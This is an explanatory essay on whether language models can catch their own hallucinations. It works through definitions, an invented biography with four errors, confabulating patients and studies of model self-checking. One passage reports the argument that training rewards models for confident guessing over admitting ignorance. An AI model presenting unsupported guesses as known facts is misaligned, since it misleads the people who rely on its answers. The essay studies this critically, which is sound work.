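# Can a language model catch its own hallucinations without an independent check?

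## What is a hallucination, and what does it take to catch one?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model produces a fluent statement that is false or unsupported and presents it as known. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there, but a language model's hallucinations don't involve perception. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, says general-purpose AI cannot yet produce text that is very reliably free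 of false statements.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Her birthday is", for an obscure person, it may spread over many dates, and the software picks one in the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to what the training fits the model to. It argues that producing one word at a time is not the cause, since human speakers do that too.

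The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, and adjust its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Its usual score is perplexity, whose logarithm, for a text of $N$ tokens, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

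A lower figure is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct next token has risen from about 37 to about 45 percent. "Correct" here means "what somebody wrote", so if most web pages repeat a wrong date, a model that predicts the wrong date gets the better score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that researchers at Google DeepMind have made the general point that a low score does not prove accuracy.

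Developers then use post-training to make the base model useful. They train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that the people judging them prefer, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code, rewards correct answers.

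Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then explained how every line fitted, saying that the cube is white but looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as saying that such reasoning does not change perplexity but drastically increases what a model can do.

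Two small tests by Kalai and colleagues show when extra reasoning steps help. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model without a reasoning stage, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. R1, a related model that does reason, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. It could do this because the question contained everything needed for the answer. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Extra steps can't recover a date that the model didn't retain from training.

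### Rival definitions

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" to mean different things. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how its meaning has changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, it meant anything the document did not support, even if true. It is now used loosely for factual errors in general. The paper gives the example of a model that reads the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would call this a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct.

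They propose that nobody should use the word without first specifying a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task (a document, a database, the real world), along with how much of it the model could see and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output is then a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false in that reference world. They leave out the case of a model that registers its own uncertainty but has learned in training to sound sure. The distinction is useful for anyone repairing a model, but someone reading the false sentence can't tell which case it is, so the broader definition covers both. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) is narrower still, using the medical word "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and also change arbitrarily from one attempt to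 the next.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that disagrees with the model's training data or with the user's input. It treats truth about the world as a separate matter, "factuality". For example, if a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date after the Paris Games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination under this definition.

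Bang and colleagues hold that judging factuality requires an oracle, a source of right answers outside the model, whereas the standard for hallucination can be internal, such as the model's training data. But a running model can't look things up in its training data; it has only the weights that training produced. In practice, someone still has to check its answers against an outside source. For their own test, Bang and colleagues took questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models had trained on it.

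*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. A claim to have cut hallucinations by 40 percent means little without a stated definition. There is also little reason to expect one remedy to work for all hallucinations. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark to the work of Liu and colleagues, treats misreading a fact, misremembering an earlier decision and trusting misinformation as different failures that need different remedies.

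### Four errors in one biography

Suppose somebody gives a model the obituary of Hedda Varnholt, an invented Austrian hydrologist, and asks for a short biography. The model writes:

> Hedda Varnholt was born in Graz on 14 March 1931 and grew up as an only child. She studied in Vienna and spent forty years measuring floods on the river Mur. In winter she measured the current by lying on the riverbed overnight, and wrote up her notes over breakfast. According to her obituary, she won the state medal for science in 1978. After her death in 2009, her younger brother Emil gave her notebooks to the city library.

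Suppose also that the parish register has her birth on 9 November, and that the obituary contains neither a birth date nor a medal.

| Passage | Kind of error | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 14 March | False fact | The register, or some other record of her birth |
| The medal, "according to her obituary" | Claim that its cited source does not support | The obituary |
| An only child with a younger brother | Self-contradiction | The biography alone |
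| A night on the riverbed | Consistent but absurd | The biography, plus knowing that people drown |

Anyone who has the obituary open can easily catch the medal. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about direct contradictions. If a document puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome, comparing the two can be enough. In Varnholt's case, the comparison shows that the claim is unsupported, but it could still be true if the obituary writer left the medal out. The model has what it needs to find the mistake because the user supplied the obituary, which would not be the case if the model had cited one from memory.

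The night on the riverbed is unusual. No sentence in the biography conflicts with it, so a check for contradictions finds nothing, but readers can still catch it using ordinary background knowledge, without looking anything up.

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers mark over 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs of news-style text, some written by people and some by the models of the time. Separate labels covered self-contradictions, violations of common sense (100,000 astronauts living above the South Pole), facts the reader knew to be wrong (Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan), and statements the reader would have to search for ("Needs Google"). The choice between the last two labels depends on what the reader knows, since someone who had never heard of Trudeau would have to search for him too. The human-written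 news had the most "Needs Google" marks, so needing outside information is not a sign of error. Informative writing normally contains statements that readers would have to look up, which is why false facts are so hard to notice in it.

An editor with no access to any records could make the biography coherent by changing Emil to a cousin and the night on the riverbed to an afternoon on a bridge with a current meter. Its parts would then agree with one another and with ordinary background knowledge, but it would still have the wrong birthday and the unsupported medal. Any other day of 1931 would fit as well as 14 March, so there are 365 equally coherent versions, of which 364 have the wrong birthday, and checking for coherence can't identify the right one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reports that, in practice, methods that test a model's answers for consistency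 can find logical contradictions without outside evidence but struggle with subtle factual errors.

Incoherence is more informative. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, and a reader can tell that without consulting a record. Absurdity is weaker evidence, because true stories are sometimes strange.

### Detecting, locating, correcting, declining

Even the contradiction about Emil shows only that "only child" and "younger brother" can't both be right, not which of them is wrong. Varnholt may have had a brother, or Emil may have been a cousin. Detection means judging that something is wrong. Locating the error means finding the words at fault, and correction means replacing them with the right ones, which requires someone to know or find out about the family.

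*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested detecting, locating and correcting errors separately. The researchers took answers from a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit and used a model to reverse a claim or swap a term in each, for instance "RNA" for "DNA". They kept 1,001 altered answers that human annotators found coherent and false, so looking for contradictions would not have helped much. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, correctly judged whether an answer contained an error 67 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. It located the swapped term in 47 percent of cases. When the researchers marked the wrong term, it restored the original in 28 percent.

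These three figures are not directly comparable. Random guessing does fairly well at judging but would almost never supply a missing scientific term, and Wang and colleagues accepted only the exact original wording, so a good synonym counted as a failure. Newer models may well do better on all three tasks. The wrongly marked passages are more telling, because about 61 percent of them, across the models tested, had nothing to do with the actual error. A model can therefore judge an answer correctly and still mark the wrong words.

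A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. "I have no record of her date of birth" would have removed the false birthday from the biography without requiring the model to know the right one, but it wouldn't have supplied the date. Liu and colleagues give the example of a software agent whose internal picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent reports that it is unsure how to proceed, it avoids a false statement, but the form remains unsent.

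### Grounding, calibration and independence

Grounding is a connection between a system's statements and something outside the text it generates, such as a document, a measurement, a program's output or perception. The obituary grounds the biography, but the medal shows that a model can have a source available and still depart from it.

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain. Suppose a model writes a hundred biographies, gives each birthday 60 percent confidence, and gets sixty right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but forty of the birthdays are wrong. The confidence figure is a good reason to look up the dates, but you can't tell from it which forty to change.

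An independent check tests an answer without simply repeating the errors of the system that produced it. The parish register is one such check, because a clerk who misheard the date in 1931 would have done so for reasons unrelated to how a language model goes wrong. Asking the same model again is a much weaker test. It would have flagged Kalai's three birthdays, because they differed, but if the training data contained one wrong date many times, the model may repeat that date at every attempt. Farquhar and colleagues say that their own method, which compares repeated answers, does not help with consistent errors of this sort. A second company's model is not necessarily independent either, since it was trained on many of the same web pages and may have learned the same wrong date.

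The central question is whether a language model can detect its own false or absurd statements using only the text and its trained weights. Doing so reliably may require a check from outside the model, or something inside the model may err differently enough from its output to serve as the check.

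## Why are language models compared with patients who cannot see their own errors?

Some people with brain damage confabulate, meaning they give false accounts of their own situation fluently and in good faith. Some of these patients seem able to produce explanations as well as before but less able to reject bad ones. Several writers have argued that language models have much the same problem.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

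Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech. After the operation, an experimenter can therefore show a picture only to the half that can't talk about it.

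The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed one such patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. When they asked him to point to matching cards, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When the experimenter asked why, he answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*). In another test, the experimenters gave the instruction to stand up only to the right hemisphere. The patient stood and explained that he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

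Gazzaniga attributes these answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a system that explains whatever the person does and is only as good as the information it receives. *Space-related confabulations after right hemisphere damage* (Bartolomeo, de Vito and Seidel Malkinson, 2017) credits the philosopher William Hirstein with the point that, on this account, the interpreter seems unable to evaluate its input.

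The shovel story is plausible, though, and most people given a claw, a chicken and a shovel would probably come up with something similar. Only someone who knows about the snow can tell that it is false, just as only someone who knows the real birthday can tell that the one in the Varnholt biography is wrong. It is striking that the patient gave this explanation instead of saying he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. But the experiment can't show what happens when a person has the relevant evidence and still gives a false account.

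### Denying a paralysed arm

Patients with anosognosia have evidence of their impairment, or could easily get it. Joseph Babinski introduced the term in 1914 for people who did not acknowledge that one side of their body was paralysed. If a doctor asks such a patient to lift both arms, the patient lifts the healthy one and says that both went up. In figures collected by Bartolomeo and colleagues, 54 percent of patients with paralysis after right-hemisphere damage had the condition, compared with 9 percent after left-hemisphere damage. The real gap may be smaller, because left-sided damage often impairs speech and doctors usually find anosognosia by asking questions. The condition tends to pass. One study found it in 32 percent of patients three days after a stroke, 18 percent after a week and 5 percent after six months.

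Marcel and colleagues, whose work Marinsek and colleagues review, asked patients how well they could perform tasks that needed the paralysed limb. Only patients with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated their ability just after trying a task and failing, even though the failure had given them the information to correct their answer.

A 1981 story-retelling experiment by Wapner and colleagues is closer to what a language model does, because the material was text. The researchers put nonsensical elements into stories and asked people to retell them. According to the review *Delusions and the Right Hemisphere* (2017), healthy people and patients with left-hemisphere injuries looked puzzled at these elements and left them out, while patients with right-hemisphere injuries kept them and added justifications. Someone who retold Varnholt's biography this way would keep the night on the riverbed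 and might justify it by adding that the current is easier to feel in the dark.

The researchers also had the impression that these patients were dimly aware that something didn't fit, but were unwilling or unable to call it wrong. Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a paralysed woman who told a doctor she could move her left limbs, but burst into tears when the doctor asked her to move them. They suggest that her right hemisphere held knowledge that never reached her speech. This is one interpretation of one patient, but a language model might also register that something is wrong without any sign of it in its output.

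### Two faults rather than one

People with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Seeing a familiar face normally produces a small emotional response, which researchers can measure as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. In Capgras patients this response is weak. They recognise the face, but it doesn't feel familiar, and the belief in an impostor is a way of explaining that.

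The psychologist Brendan Maher suggested that a strange enough experience might by itself produce a delusion. But some people have the same weak response to faces as Capgras patients and no delusion, so something else must differ between the two groups. Max Coltheart, Martin Davies and their colleagues therefore proposed a two-factor theory. The first fault causes an abnormal experience, which prompts an explanation. This fault varies with the delusion. For example, a face may arouse no feeling, or an arm may send back no signals. The second fault stops the patient from rejecting an implausible explanation. Coltheart and colleagues think it is always a defect in a "belief evaluation system" in the right frontal lobe.

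Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction* (2005) also traces confabulation to two failures. Damage to a perceptual or memory system produces an ill-grounded claim, and damage to checking processes in the frontal lobes lets it through. By his definition, a person confabulates when they confidently make a claim they believe, the thought behind it is ill-grounded, and they should know that it is ill-grounded but don't. The claim needn't be false, since a confabulator can be right by luck.

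In the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran's more dramatic version, the left hemisphere maintains a model of the situation and explains away whatever doesn't fit, while the right hemisphere acts as an "anomaly detector" that forces a revision once the misfits pass some threshold. The favourite evidence for this comes from irrigating the left ear with cold water, which mainly activates the right hemisphere. When Bisiach and colleagues did this to a woman who believed that her left arm belonged to her mother, she recognised the arm as her own for up to two hours.

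One explanation is that a dormant checker started working again. Another, suggested by Bartolomeo and colleagues, is that the stimulation may improve how the brain combines signals about the limb. They note that looking at the arm in a mirror can have the same effect. In two-factor terms, the water may have repaired the abnormal experience without changing the belief evaluation system, in which case better information was enough to correct the belief.

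### How strong is the case for the right hemisphere?

*Lesion-Related Delusional Misidentification Syndromes* (Darby and Prasad, 2016) reviews 61 reported cases in which a brain injury was followed by a delusion about the identity of people or places. In 28 cases something familiar seemed strange, in 27 something strange seemed familiar, and six patients had both kinds. The injury involved the right hemisphere in 92 percent of cases and the right frontal lobe in 63 percent. The review includes only people who had such delusions, so it can't be used to estimate how many people with right frontal damage develop them.

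A later study, *Finding the imposter* (2017), may account for some of these exceptions. It examined which brain regions are normally connected to the injured area in 17 cases. MDedge's *Lesion network mapping may untangle neuroanatomic areas mediating delusions* reports that all 17 injuries had functional connections to the retrosplenial cortex, which earlier studies link to familiarity, and 16 had connections to the right frontal cortex. A single injury could therefore disturb both the sense of familiarity and the evaluation of beliefs, which fits the idea of two faults without requiring two separate injuries.

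Marinsek and colleagues try to explain more than delusions. They propose that the left hemisphere tends to reduce uncertainty by producing explanations, and that the right tends to resolve inconsistency by rejecting them. They cite Deglin and Kinsbourne, who gave patients the same puzzles before electroconvulsive therapy and again when the treatment had temporarily suppressed one hemisphere. One puzzle said that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, and asked whether Zambia has a flag. With the right hemisphere suppressed, a patient answered that it did. With the left suppressed, the same patient asked, "how can I know whether it has a flag or not?" The confident answer was correct. A person who relied only on the cautious style would make fewer unfounded claims but would also reject good inferences.

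Other experiments conflicted with the proposal. Tsujii and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt one side of the frontal cortex before people judged arguments whose logic conflicted with their beliefs. If the right side keeps reasoning tied to knowledge of the world, disrupting the left should have made people rely more on their beliefs. Instead, disrupting the right side increased that reliance, and disrupting the left eliminated it. Marinsek and colleagues call this the strongest evidence against their proposal.

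Split-brain patients are also a problem for the theory, because their speaking hemisphere has lost its direct link to the supposed evaluator, yet they don't become delusional. Marinsek and colleagues reply that these patients lack the abnormal experience that would call for a bizarre explanation, and that the left hemisphere probably has some evaluative ability. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that neither job belongs wholly to one side. *Delusions and the Right Hemisphere*, which favors the theory, calls the evidence "circumstantial" and notes that right-hemisphere dysfunction sometimes occurs without any delusion.

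The patients' failures are also narrow. Some people who disown a left arm have no other delusions. Bartolomeo and colleagues retell a 1913 case of a man who insisted that a woman was lying in bed to his left, but talked normally about everyday matters and the rest of his health. If he had lost a general faculty of common sense, it is hard to see why only the left side of his body was affected.

### From patients to language models

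In a short opinion article, *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) apply the comparison to language models. They prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing, and they use it to mean incorrect details that are not detected as incorrect when the model produces them. They note that confabulation often accompanies right-hemisphere damage, and they liken the models to a left hemisphere working without the right, productive and confident but short of context.

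As a remedy in medicine, they propose a human overseer, who would play the role of the right hemisphere. They also expect that several specialised models will very soon interact in a structured way, much as connected brain regions do. They ran no experiment on either arrangement.

It is doubtful that the randomness of a model's output accounts for its tendency to confabulate, though Smith and colleagues say it probably does. Randomness explains why a model may give three different birthdays in three attempts. But a model that always picked the most probable date would give the same date every time, and for an obscure person that date would usually still be wrong.

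The patients show that people can lose the ability to reject a bad explanation while keeping the ability to produce one. Fluent, well-reasoned prose is therefore weak evidence that any checking took place, and it makes sense to ask whether a language model has a checking process at all. Evidence from patients can't answer that question, because a language model is not a damaged human mind. Its training may have produced a good evaluator, a poor one or none, and only tests on models can show which.

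The neurology also doesn't show that the check has to come from outside. In healthy people, the evaluator that these patients seem to lack is part of the same brain and learned from the same experiences. A healthy woman doesn't need a second person to tell her that her arm is not her mother's. If anything, this suggests that a separate component inside a model could check its output. The snow scene suggests instead that the checker needs different information, since the right hemisphere could have corrected the story only because it had received a picture that the left had not. The two remedies that Smith and colleagues propose differ in this respect. A doctor who has examined the patient knows things that the model was never told, whereas several models reading the same notes do not.

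Smith and colleagues took their account of the hemispheres from Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist and former literary scholar whose claims are much broader than theirs. In *The Master and His Emissary* (2009) and *The Matter with Things*, he argues that both hemispheres take part in nearly everything but attend to the world differently. A bird, for example, has to focus narrowly on a seed among the grit while watching broadly for predators. McGilchrist assigns the narrow attention to the left hemisphere and the broad attention to the right. In his view, the left works with a simplified map of the world, while the right deals with the world itself. He thinks modern Western culture has come to trust the map too much. Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022), a favourable review, calls his version far more sophisticated than the popular one,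 but grants that talk of left and right brains deserves some of its bad reputation and that almost any statement about the brain has a counterexample.

In his 2026 Boyle Lecture on science and religion, McGilchrist compared the left hemisphere's world to artificial intelligence, saying that each refers only to itself and has no outside view of its own limits. He added that a simulation, however detailed, comes no closer to being the thing it simulates. Smith and colleagues expect engineers to build rough counterparts of the right hemisphere, but on McGilchrist's view, more machinery of the same kind would only produce more representations of the world. His description fits a language model on its own better than a product that can search the web or run a program, although he might regard search results as more representations too.

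McGilchrist and Marinsek and colleagues also emphasise different functions of the right hemisphere. Marinsek and colleagues emphasise detecting conflict between two statements, or between a statement and what the person already knows. A system with only text and stored knowledge could in principle do that, and it would catch the errors about Varnholt's younger brother and the night on the riverbed. McGilchrist emphasises contact with the world, which a system would need to find the right birthday. Calling both functions "the right hemisphere" makes it easy to use evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other.

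### Hallucination, confabulation or plain error

Some critics reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) considers "confabulation" more apt, but objects that both words refer to a malfunction. A model produces a probable continuation whether it invents a birthday or gets one right. Hirstein's definition is also hard to apply to models, because the standard for what a patient "should know" comes from healthy people, and there is no healthy language model to provide an equivalent.

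The critics use the word "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that nothing in the process of producing the text checks whether it is true. That is too strong a description of how current models are made, since developers reward correct answers in mathematics and code during training. It is more accurate for obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday.

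In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) would drop the hallucination, confabulation and bullshit metaphors. They hold that a metaphor fails if the two things compared are too different, if nobody can say which features correspond, or if the thing used for comparison is itself unclear. They argue that confabulation is unclear because researchers use the word for memory disorders, things people say and badly supported beliefs, in healthy people as well as patients. Narrowing it to false memories doesn't help, since a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Human confabulation also seems to serve a purpose, helping people make sense of events that matter to them, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence of that in chatbots. They reject "bullshit" because it implies that the speaker has an agenda. In the version published in *Synthese* in 2026, they name only hallucinating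 and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors.

These objections weaken the claim that a chatbot is in the same state as a patient, but they do less to weaken a comparison of behaviour. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) defend the behavioural comparison in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* They argue that an observer sees both chatbot and patient fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. They also don't count an error as confabulation if the model learned it from its training data, since the model is then misinformed. A reader who sees only the wrong birthday can't tell whether the model confabulated it or learned it.

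Pantsar and Fabry suggest plain words such as "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect", which avoid that difficulty and imply nothing about minds. But these words don't cover everything people call a hallucination, since a claim such as the one about Varnholt's medal can be unsupported and still true.

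## What does the argument claim, and where can it be doubted?

The comparison with patients suggests an argument about language models that doesn't depend on neurology:

1. Developers train a language model to continue text plausibly.
2. When the model judges an answer, it draws on the same knowledge and habits that produced the answer.
3. A mistake that seemed plausible when the model wrote it will therefore seem plausible when the model reviews it.
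4. So only a separate source can expose the mistake.

Premise 1 leaves out the rewards for correct answers in post-training, though it fits an obscure fact such as Hedda Varnholt's birthday well enough. Even there, the model may have had some way to doubt the date but given it anyway, since Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Recognising and recalling

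Premise 2 is true in that writing and reviewing use the same weights. But a review asks the model a different question, and the answer may draw on knowledge that the first question didn't bring out. People can often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found something similar in language models. They trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and then asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. The models could judge a proposed cure before they could name one. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to name the cure much faster than the ability to judge one.

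The researchers then tested commercial models on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time. When they proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the true ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. If two fans disagreed about a score and one was right, the model would accept only the correct score about 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2 percent of the time.

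This is good evidence against premise 2 as it stands. However, one of the fans had to supply the right score, and the researchers supplied the false ones. A model may be worse at rejecting its own mistakes, as premise 3 implies. Davidson and colleagues found some evidence for this using the weekly Billboard music chart. Models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later. A model that remembers the chart imprecisely would tend to make the second kind of mistake, naming a song from an adjacent week.

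In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers to each question from a model, had the same model rate them, and measured how much more accurate the highly rated answers were than the full set. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point for every model tested, including one that answered 41 percent correctly. These were older base models, and newer ones may do better. The two studies are compatible, because a model can be fairly good at recognising a true statement that someone else proposes but poor at rejecting its own false ones.

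### Missing and unused information

A review can fail because the model lacks the information it needs, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. The argument doesn't distinguish between these cases, but an outside source is necessary only when the model lacks the information.

Suppose Varnholt's birthday, 9 November, appears only in the parish register, and that neither the training data nor the user's question contains any trace of it. Call the birthday $B$, and call everything the model has to work with $M$: its weights, the question and any random numbers it uses. Whatever procedure $g$ the model applies to $M$, its chance of naming the right day is

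$$P(g(M)=B)=\sum_b P(g(M)=b)\,P(B=b)\le \max_b P(B=b)\approx \frac{1}{365}.$$

The limit is the same whether the procedure is a single guess or a month of reflection. Huang and Block (2024) make the general point in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can't, by evaluating its own output, create information it doesn't already contain.

A model that lacks the date can't correct the birthday without help, but it might still detect that it has no record of the date and that its answer was therefore a guess.

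Suppose somebody asks a model to write 8,633 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and it answers 87 × 99. That product is 8,700 − 87, or 8,613, which is 20 too small, though the answer looks reasonable because both numbers are about the right size and 7 × 9 ends in 3. The model needed no new information to find this error. Finding the right answer takes longer. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order has to reject 23 before discovering that 89 × 97 works.

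The factorisation is a counterexample to premise 3, because the mistake was plausible when the model wrote it, but a simple review exposes it. The review must include carrying out the multiplication. If the model only considers whether "87 × 99" looks right, it may well approve the answer for the same reason it wrote it.

Checking is easier than producing for many puzzles and mathematical problems. Davidson and colleagues call the difference provable, which is too strong, because it depends on the P versus NP question, the open problem of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The difference is real enough in practice to test, and Song and colleagues looked for it in four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, solved 8.8 percent of them, and selecting among its answers by its own ratings raised that by 17 percentage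 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, although they had the same rules and grids, so a model can have all the information needed to check an answer and still lack the skill to use it.

Repeating the process has limits too. When Song and colleagues retrained models on answers to school mathematics problems that the models themselves had approved, the benefit of further self-checking nearly vanished within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

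Training leaves only a faint trace of some facts, which puts them between the birthday and the factorisation. Suppose a model had learned Varnholt's birthday about as well as GPT 5.4 had learned the basketball scores, and it asked itself about each day of the year. With the same error rates, it would have an 80 percent chance of accepting the correct date, 9 November, but would also accept about 44 of the 364 wrong dates. That would narrow the search considerably without settling it. Davidson and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often models produced the right fact.

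### What "independent" can mean

The conclusion calls for a "separate source", which could mean several things. The birthday shows how they differ.

| Meaning of "independent" | Example | Would it expose the wrong birthday? |
|---|---|---|
| Another module | A fact-checking component trained on the same text | Only if it retained something that the writer did not |
| Other training data | A model trained on Austrian parish records | Yes, if it learned the entry |
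| Errors on different items | Any checker that tends to be right where the writer is wrong | Often, whatever the checker is made of |
| Contact with the world | Someone who opens the register | Yes, unless the clerk made a mistake |

To catch a model's mistakes in general, a checker needs to make its own mistakes on different items. Suppose a model and a checker each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the checker will miss about 10 of the model's 100 mistakes. If they get exactly the same questions wrong, it will miss all 100. A separate module or different training data may reduce the overlap, but neither is guaranteed to. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on past share prices. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they were wrong together at over twice the rate expected by chance. At that rate, the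 checker in the example would miss somewhat more than 20 mistakes instead of 10, which would make it less reliable but still useful.

A single model's checks can also be partly independent of its answers in this sense. For example, a model makes mistakes in different places when it multiplies two numbers than when it guesses them. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking a model to rate its answers gave only loosely related ratings. For the largest Qwen-2 model, keeping only the answers that passed three such tests improved accuracy by nearly 3.7 percentage points, compared with at most 2.5 for any single test.

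When a model is missing a fact, the checker also needs some connection to the fact itself, even an indirect one through a register, a photograph of the register and a database. A second module without such a connection is subject to the same 1 in 365 limit.

### Strong, middle and weak versions

The strong version of the argument is that no single model can notice its own errors. A single model that picked out its own wrong answers better than chance, without outside help, would refute this, and the Sudoku result already does. Treating Sudoku as a special case would mean giving up the strong version.

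The middle version is that a model can notice its errors, but not reliably. To refute it, researchers would need a model that reviewed its own work in many subjects, caught nearly all of its mistakes and rarely rejected a correct answer. The test would have to include false statements of fact that the model makes confidently, since arithmetic alone would be too easy. Researchers would also have to define "nearly all" as a number that suits the use. Missing one error in a hundred might be acceptable in a pub quiz but not in calculating drug doses. Even if this version is true of one generation of models, it could be false of the next.

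The weak version of the argument is that a model needs outside evidence to correct some of its errors. For example, a model needs it to correct a wrong birthday when the right one isn't in its training data. If every page in the training data repeats the same wrong date, the model may need outside evidence even to detect the error. Without information about the facts, a model could correct such errors only by luck, so the weak version is safe. But it leaves open how many of a model's errors are of this kind.

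### Gary Marcus and the missing world model

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and, according to Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. He makes the strong version of the argument in *Humans versus Machines*, where he writes that a language model's true and false statements come from the same statistical process, and that models are "incapable of fact-checking their own work".

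Marcus's example in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* is a biography of the actor Harry Shearer by Google's AI Overviews. It called Shearer British, though he was born in Los Angeles, and gave the wrong name for his character in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. Marcus suggests that words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", and complains that a two-second look at Wikipedia would have supplied most of the facts. He blames the lack of a database of records and of a "world model", an internal representation of how things are. He also writes that models on their own may never be able to check their output "reliably", which is closer to the middle version. AI Overviews is part of a search engine, so the example also suggests that access to outside information is not enough.

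The best reply is that true and false statements can be distinguishable even if the same process produces them. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that the internal activity of reasoning models carries information about whether an answer is correct, and that the models make too little use of it. If so, the models already contain some of the information needed for a check. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raises a different objection in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He thinks that people have world models only in the sense that their messy habits of thought approximate one when they work well. If he is right, lacking a neat, separate world model would not by itself prevent a system from checking its work.

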